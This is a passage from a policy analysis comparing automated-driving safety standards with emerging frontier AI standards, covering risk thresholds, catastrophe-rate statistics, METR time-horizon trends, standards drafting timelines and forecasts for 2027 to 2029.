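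Measure 4.1 of the Code, published in July 2025, requires a developer to define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. SB 53, signed that September, requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds may have several tiers. The companies' basic idea had entered a European code and a California statute within about two years of the first framework.

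The dates are consistent with the idea moving from company policy into law, but they don't show who passed it from one text to the next. METR had proposed frameworks before any company published one, and the Code's drafters consulted many other people. The specific wording is easier to trace because it appears only in the companies' documents. Neither Measure 4.1 nor SB 53 defines the amateur, the baseline or the amount of help. By July 2026 Anthropic had narrowed its own version to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", changing wording that neither text had prescribed.

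## How far the driving record predicts the AI one

Frontier developers, the EU and California have all adopted the idea of a danger threshold, but none has settled how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The self-driving standards left a similar gap. The two gaps may have different causes, though, and the driving record is a good guide to AI standards only where the causes are the same.

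### What the two fields share

In both fields, a few companies hold most of the expertise. In AI, a dozen or so frontier developers know the most about how the strongest models fail, so they, or people who work closely with them, are likely to write many of the first drafts of standards. But others can also take the initiative, as Singapore did with its testing proposal to SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI.

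The right behavior for a learned system is also hard to specify. A dangerous question about chemistry, which might come from a student or a poisoner, is at least as hard to define as a pedestrian. When a committee can't specify the right answer, it tends to specify the work engineers must do. This is a good reason to expect process standards for frontier AI, whoever sits on the committee.

Neither automated driving nor AI has an agreed level of acceptable risk, and for AI the disagreement can extend to what the law allows. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said it would be illegal in Britain to apply a standard built on the American four-fifths rule, which treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. For frontier models, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that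 like-minded governments should agree on safety thresholds among themselves, because these thresholds reflect how much risk a country will take.

### Where frontier AI differs

| | Automated driving | Frontier AI | Likely effect on AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | One task, often under set conditions | Almost anything a user can describe | Vaguer requirements |
| Benchmark | A human driver | No obvious equivalent for severe risks | Less chance of an agreed limit |
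| Evidence | Crashes per mile | Incidents, with no natural unit of use | Harder to compare compliance with results |
| Cause of harm | Mostly accidents | Accidents and deliberate misuse | Tests go out of date sooner |
| Size of harm | Usually a few people per crash | Possibly thousands of people or more | More pressure for binding rules, but less data to base them on |
| Official powers | Approval or recall | Strong in the EU, patchy in the United States | Uneven enforcement |

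Most of these differences make outcome requirements less likely for frontier AI than they were for cars. The size of the possible harm could make them more likely, because a government that fears a catastrophe may not wait for a standards committee to act.

Deliberate misuse can make a chatbot's past failure rate a very poor guide to its future one. Suppose a robotaxi fails at one junction in a million. Passengers have no reason to seek out that junction, so last year's failure rate is a fair guide to next year's. But if a chatbot gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in a million, attackers will look for that prompt, and once somebody posts it online, anyone can use it.

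Outsiders can also see less of the evidence about frontier AI than about automated driving. NHTSA makes robotaxi operators report crashes, so outsiders can count them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe where the redactions mattered, so the public learned more than it would from a private UL 4600 assessment, though nobody outside could check the reasoning.

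The gap in official powers between the two fields has narrowed. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can impose fines and have a general-purpose model withdrawn or recalled. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In a recall, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve the weights of an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

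### Why waiting cannot establish a catastrophe rate

The zero-failure calculation from the crash data shows how different the problem is. Suppose a government would tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that frontier AI causes a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To show with 95% confidence that the true risk is no higher, the world would need this many years without one:

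T = −ln(0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000 years

Robotaxi companies can shorten the wait by putting more cars on the road, because the limit applies to each mile. Adding AI developers wouldn't shorten the wait for AI, because they would all share one limit. If ten developers each ran models for a year, they would produce ten developer-years of evidence, but each one's share of the tolerated risk would be a tenth as large, so the wait would still be 3,000 years.

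The record so far is weak evidence of how often frontier models cause catastrophes. Even if they have caused none in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the same method can't rule out a rate of one every 16 months (4 ÷ 3.0 = 1.33 years).

Choosing another unit can make this record sound much better. If people had held a trillion conversations with AI models over those four years (an invented figure), a company could announce that the rate was below three catastrophes per trillion conversations, even though the record and the upper limit would be the same. A mile is a reasonable unit for cars because each additional mile adds a roughly similar amount of risk. Conversations vary much more in the risk they add, for example between one about a birthday card and one about a virus.

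Measuring the rate of AI catastrophes directly would mean waiting for too many of them. The RAND method needs about 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%, which is tolerable for minor collisions but not for catastrophes. Developers also replace their models every few months, so most of a long record would cover systems no longer in use.

Evidence about the risk of AI catastrophes has to come from other sources, such as capability tests, attacks on the safeguards, smaller incidents and a reasoned safety case. Carmakers relied on similar evidence before launch, but mileage data could later show whether their engineering judgements were sound, as it has begun to do for Waymo. There will be no such check for AI catastrophes, so the gap between following a process and being safe will probably persist longer for frontier AI than it has for cars. Counting smaller failures would help to narrow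 that gap if somebody can show that they predict the larger ones.

### Twenty months on the frontier and on a committee

METR's time horizon is the most convenient measure of how fast the models change. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

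Here is how long some of the standards took:

| Document | Starting point | Months to publication |
|---|---|---|
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | The Commission's request | 21 |
| UL 4600 | First discussions at UL | 24 |
| IEEE 2846 | Project approval | 28 |
| EN 18286 | The Commission's request | 38 |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | The early version (PAS) | 41 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The SaFAD white paper | 70 |

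The rows have different starting points, so small gaps between them mean little. Even the quickest took longer than the 20 months in which the time horizon grew 27-fold.

That figure doesn't mean models became 27 times better, partly because the two measurements used different tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the update. Models were still weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

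The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can also be harder to achieve at longer horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates human working times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the March 2025 figure were too low by that factor and the November 2026 figure too high by it, the horizon would still have grown about fivefold (27 ÷ 2.3²).

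Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than any benchmark. Naam found that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is a serious objection to forecasts of when AI will do a particular job, but it matters less for standards, where the problem is only that models change substantially while a committee is still drafting.

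METR's own tests show that the test tasks specified in a standard would go out of date. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By 8 May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The set had become inadequate for measuring the best models within just over three months, whereas ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years.

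A standard that fixed the test questions or a pass mark would have aged just as badly. One that told developers how to design a test, bring out a model's full abilities and record the results could last for years, as ISO 26262 has since 2011. Fast progress therefore gives committees a legitimate reason to prefer process standards, apart from what suits the companies. It also makes test questions and pass marks, the parts most useful to an inspector, the hardest for a committee to keep current.

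### Missy Cummings's argument for limits from outside

Missy Cummings, an automation expert who joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021, drew lessons about AI in general from self-driving cars in a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that driving systems and large language models share a weakness because both make statistical guesses without understanding the situation.

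Five lessons followed. First, automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Second, its failures are hard to predict. For example, Tesla drivers made 758 complaints about cars that braked for no apparent reason. Third, a statistical estimate is no substitute for judgement when information is missing. Fourth, models need maintenance as the world changes. Fifth, many copies together can cause problems that a single copy would not. For example, one driver got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost their connection to the company.

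Cummings concluded that companies should not police themselves, and that regulators should set operating boundaries, issue permits and hire enough technical staff to argue with industry on equal terms.

The points about maintenance and system-wide effects apply well to frontier AI. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit an articulated bus because its software had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the lidar data that showed the correct position. A mistake of this kind in a model that hundreds of products rely on could spread much further than one in a single fleet of taxis.

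The argument from statistical guessing has held up less well. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo's later data, which cover far more driving, show large reductions in injuries and insurance claims. A system can evidently guess and still hurt fewer people than human drivers do, so we can't tell how dangerous a language model is just from how it works. The contrast "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you" is also out of date, since developers now test whether their models can help people with weapons.

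The case for outside limits still holds, because it never depended on the cars being worse than human drivers. Waymo has a good injury record, for example, but its cars passed school buses illegally.

The proposed remedy transfers least well to AI. A regulator can limit a robotaxi to one city, low speeds and good weather. No such boundary exists for a general-purpose model, because the same model edits letters and answers questions about toxins. Permits by use could work for a hiring tool, and the AI Act's high-risk rules divide systems in roughly that way. For the model itself, the nearest substitute is a capability threshold, and so far the companies write their own.

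### A small sample, and some other guides

The core of the driving record is five documents that went through a standards body: ISO 26262, SOTIF, ISO/TS 5083, IEEE 2846 and UL 4600. None of them limits the harm a finished car may cause. Even if they were independent draws from a large pool of similar standards, up to 45% of the pool could still contain such a limit, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). They aren't independent, since Jack Weast co-wrote SaFAD and chaired the IEEE group, and Intel also had a seat on the UL panel. A confident prediction about AI standards therefore also needs a convincing mechanism or evidence from other industries.

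Cybersecurity is probably a better guide than driving to AI misuse, because its engineers, like AI developers, face people trying to make the product fail. It also offers another check on how long standards take. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products such as door locks, routers and operating systems. CEN and CENELEC published the first standard supporting it on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That was 21 months after the standard was requested.

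That was about 11 weeks after the Commission's deadline but three months before the date in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025).

The cybersecurity standard and EN 18286, the AI quality management standard, each took about 23 months from the day the relevant law entered into force. EN 18286 took much longer when measured from the Commission's request, but the Commission requested the AI standards before the AI Act was final and the cybersecurity standards after their own law was final. JTC 21, the European AI committee, may therefore not have been as unusually slow as its missed deadlines suggest.

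Both standards are also general process documents that came out before the detailed ones. The cybersecurity standard sets out general principles for managing risk over a product's life and leaves the detailed requirements to more than 30 other standards still in preparation.

Medical devices also fit the pattern. CENELEC (2026) lists new guidance on applying ISO 14971, the sector's risk management standard, to machine learning. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't supply any. The sector's stronger protection comes from outside reviewers, who examine many devices before sale.

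Aviation is the most hopeful comparison for anyone who wants a limit, because it shows that an authority can adopt a limit that nobody can verify by direct observation. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and observing enough flights to verify it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the ways those parts can fail together. But the calculation relies on parts with known failure rates and a design that changes slowly, and a language model has neither.

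Some standards do contain outcome limits. CENELEC (2026) lists a 2026 edition of the standard for electromagnetic emissions from equipment used in homes. Standards of this type cap the radio interference that a product may give off. A laboratory puts the product in a shielded room, measures the signal at a set distance and compares it with the cap, which the manufacturer can't choose.

Electric motors are regulated under another arrangement. Engineers define efficiency classes in a standard listed by CENELEC (2026), and politicians decide through EU law which class a new motor must reach. Weast similarly wanted governments to choose the braking rates.

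Both examples depend on a property that a laboratory can measure before sale and that does not change afterwards. A few properties of AI models, such as how accurately they transcribe speech, may come close to meeting both conditions, but how much a model would help a determined attacker is much further from meeting them. Committees could still adopt the arrangement used for motors by standardising a test and letting governments set the pass mark, if they can keep the test up to date.

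### Four forecasts for 2027 to 2029

The following forecasts are inferences from the driving record, the AI record and the comparisons above. They don't come from any standards body or published source, and the percentages are judgements, not calculations.

| Subject | Forecast | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | By 31 December 2029, SC 42 approves a project on managing frontier AI risk and starts from a text that at least one frontier developer helped to write | 55% | No such project, a starting text without developers' involvement, or no public evidence of where the text came from |
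| How long it takes | On 2 December 2027, at least two of the six other main European drafts for high-risk AI still lack a citation in the Official Journal | 75% | Citation of five or six of them by that date |
| What makes it binding | By 31 December 2028, the Commission has cited no standard for general-purpose models, and no authority has published a penalty against a frontier developer for breaching an ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC standard | 90% | One such citation or penalty |
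| Outcome thresholds | By 31 December 2028, no AI standard from SC 42 or JTC 21 sets a compulsory numerical limit on harm or error for a finished system | 90% | One such limit in a requirement, as opposed to an example or an informative annex |

The forecast about drafting is the least certain. SaFAD, RSS and UL 4600 each began as a text written outside the committee that later voted on it, and ISO's new adoption process makes that route easier. The American project on frontier AI risk, INCITS 594, is the obvious candidate to follow it, because Microsoft was a member of its parent committee and ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. But several of SC 42's current projects have starting texts or editors from outside the frontier companies.

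Secrecy in standards bodies may also decide the result. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) covers only the European standards bodies, and ISO and IEC have no equivalent watchdog.

The European forecast uses the date when the high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses such as hiring (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). EN 18286 was cited about nine months after its public enquiry ended. At that pace, a draft would have to finish its enquiry by early March 2027 to be cited in time. In February 2026, five of the six drafts had not reached enquiry. Some could still meet the date because a successful draft can skip the formal vote, which is why confidence in the forecast isn't higher.

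The schedule is tighter for general-purpose models. Even if the Commission requested its first standard for them in January 2027 and the committee worked as fast as the cybersecurity group, it would publish the standard in October 2028. Citation would take another three months, into 2029.

ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard this spring (CENELEC, 2026), but following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Any earlier penalty for a frontier developer would more likely rest on a statute or the company's failure to follow its own framework, much as Cruise's penalty rested on a reporting order.

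The forecast about thresholds has the most evidence. The driving standards, ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and ISO 14971 all let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The likely causes are systems that are hard to specify, disagreement between countries, and tests that quickly become outdated, and these apply to frontier AI at least as strongly as to cars. A narrow standard, perhaps one on speech recognition or a single type of medical image, could still set a threshold, and that would count against the forecast.

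If the four forecasts were independent, all of them would come true only about a third of the time. They probably aren't, because a single serious AI incident could speed up the committees, prompt a request for standards on general-purpose models and make governments more willing to impose a number.

A change in the law could also make the European forecasts wrong. The Commission has proposed repealing and replacing the current standardisation regulation, according to Adach. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024, according to the European Parliament. A new standardisation law that took as long as the AI Act would arrive in the second half of 2029, too late to affect three of the four forecasts.
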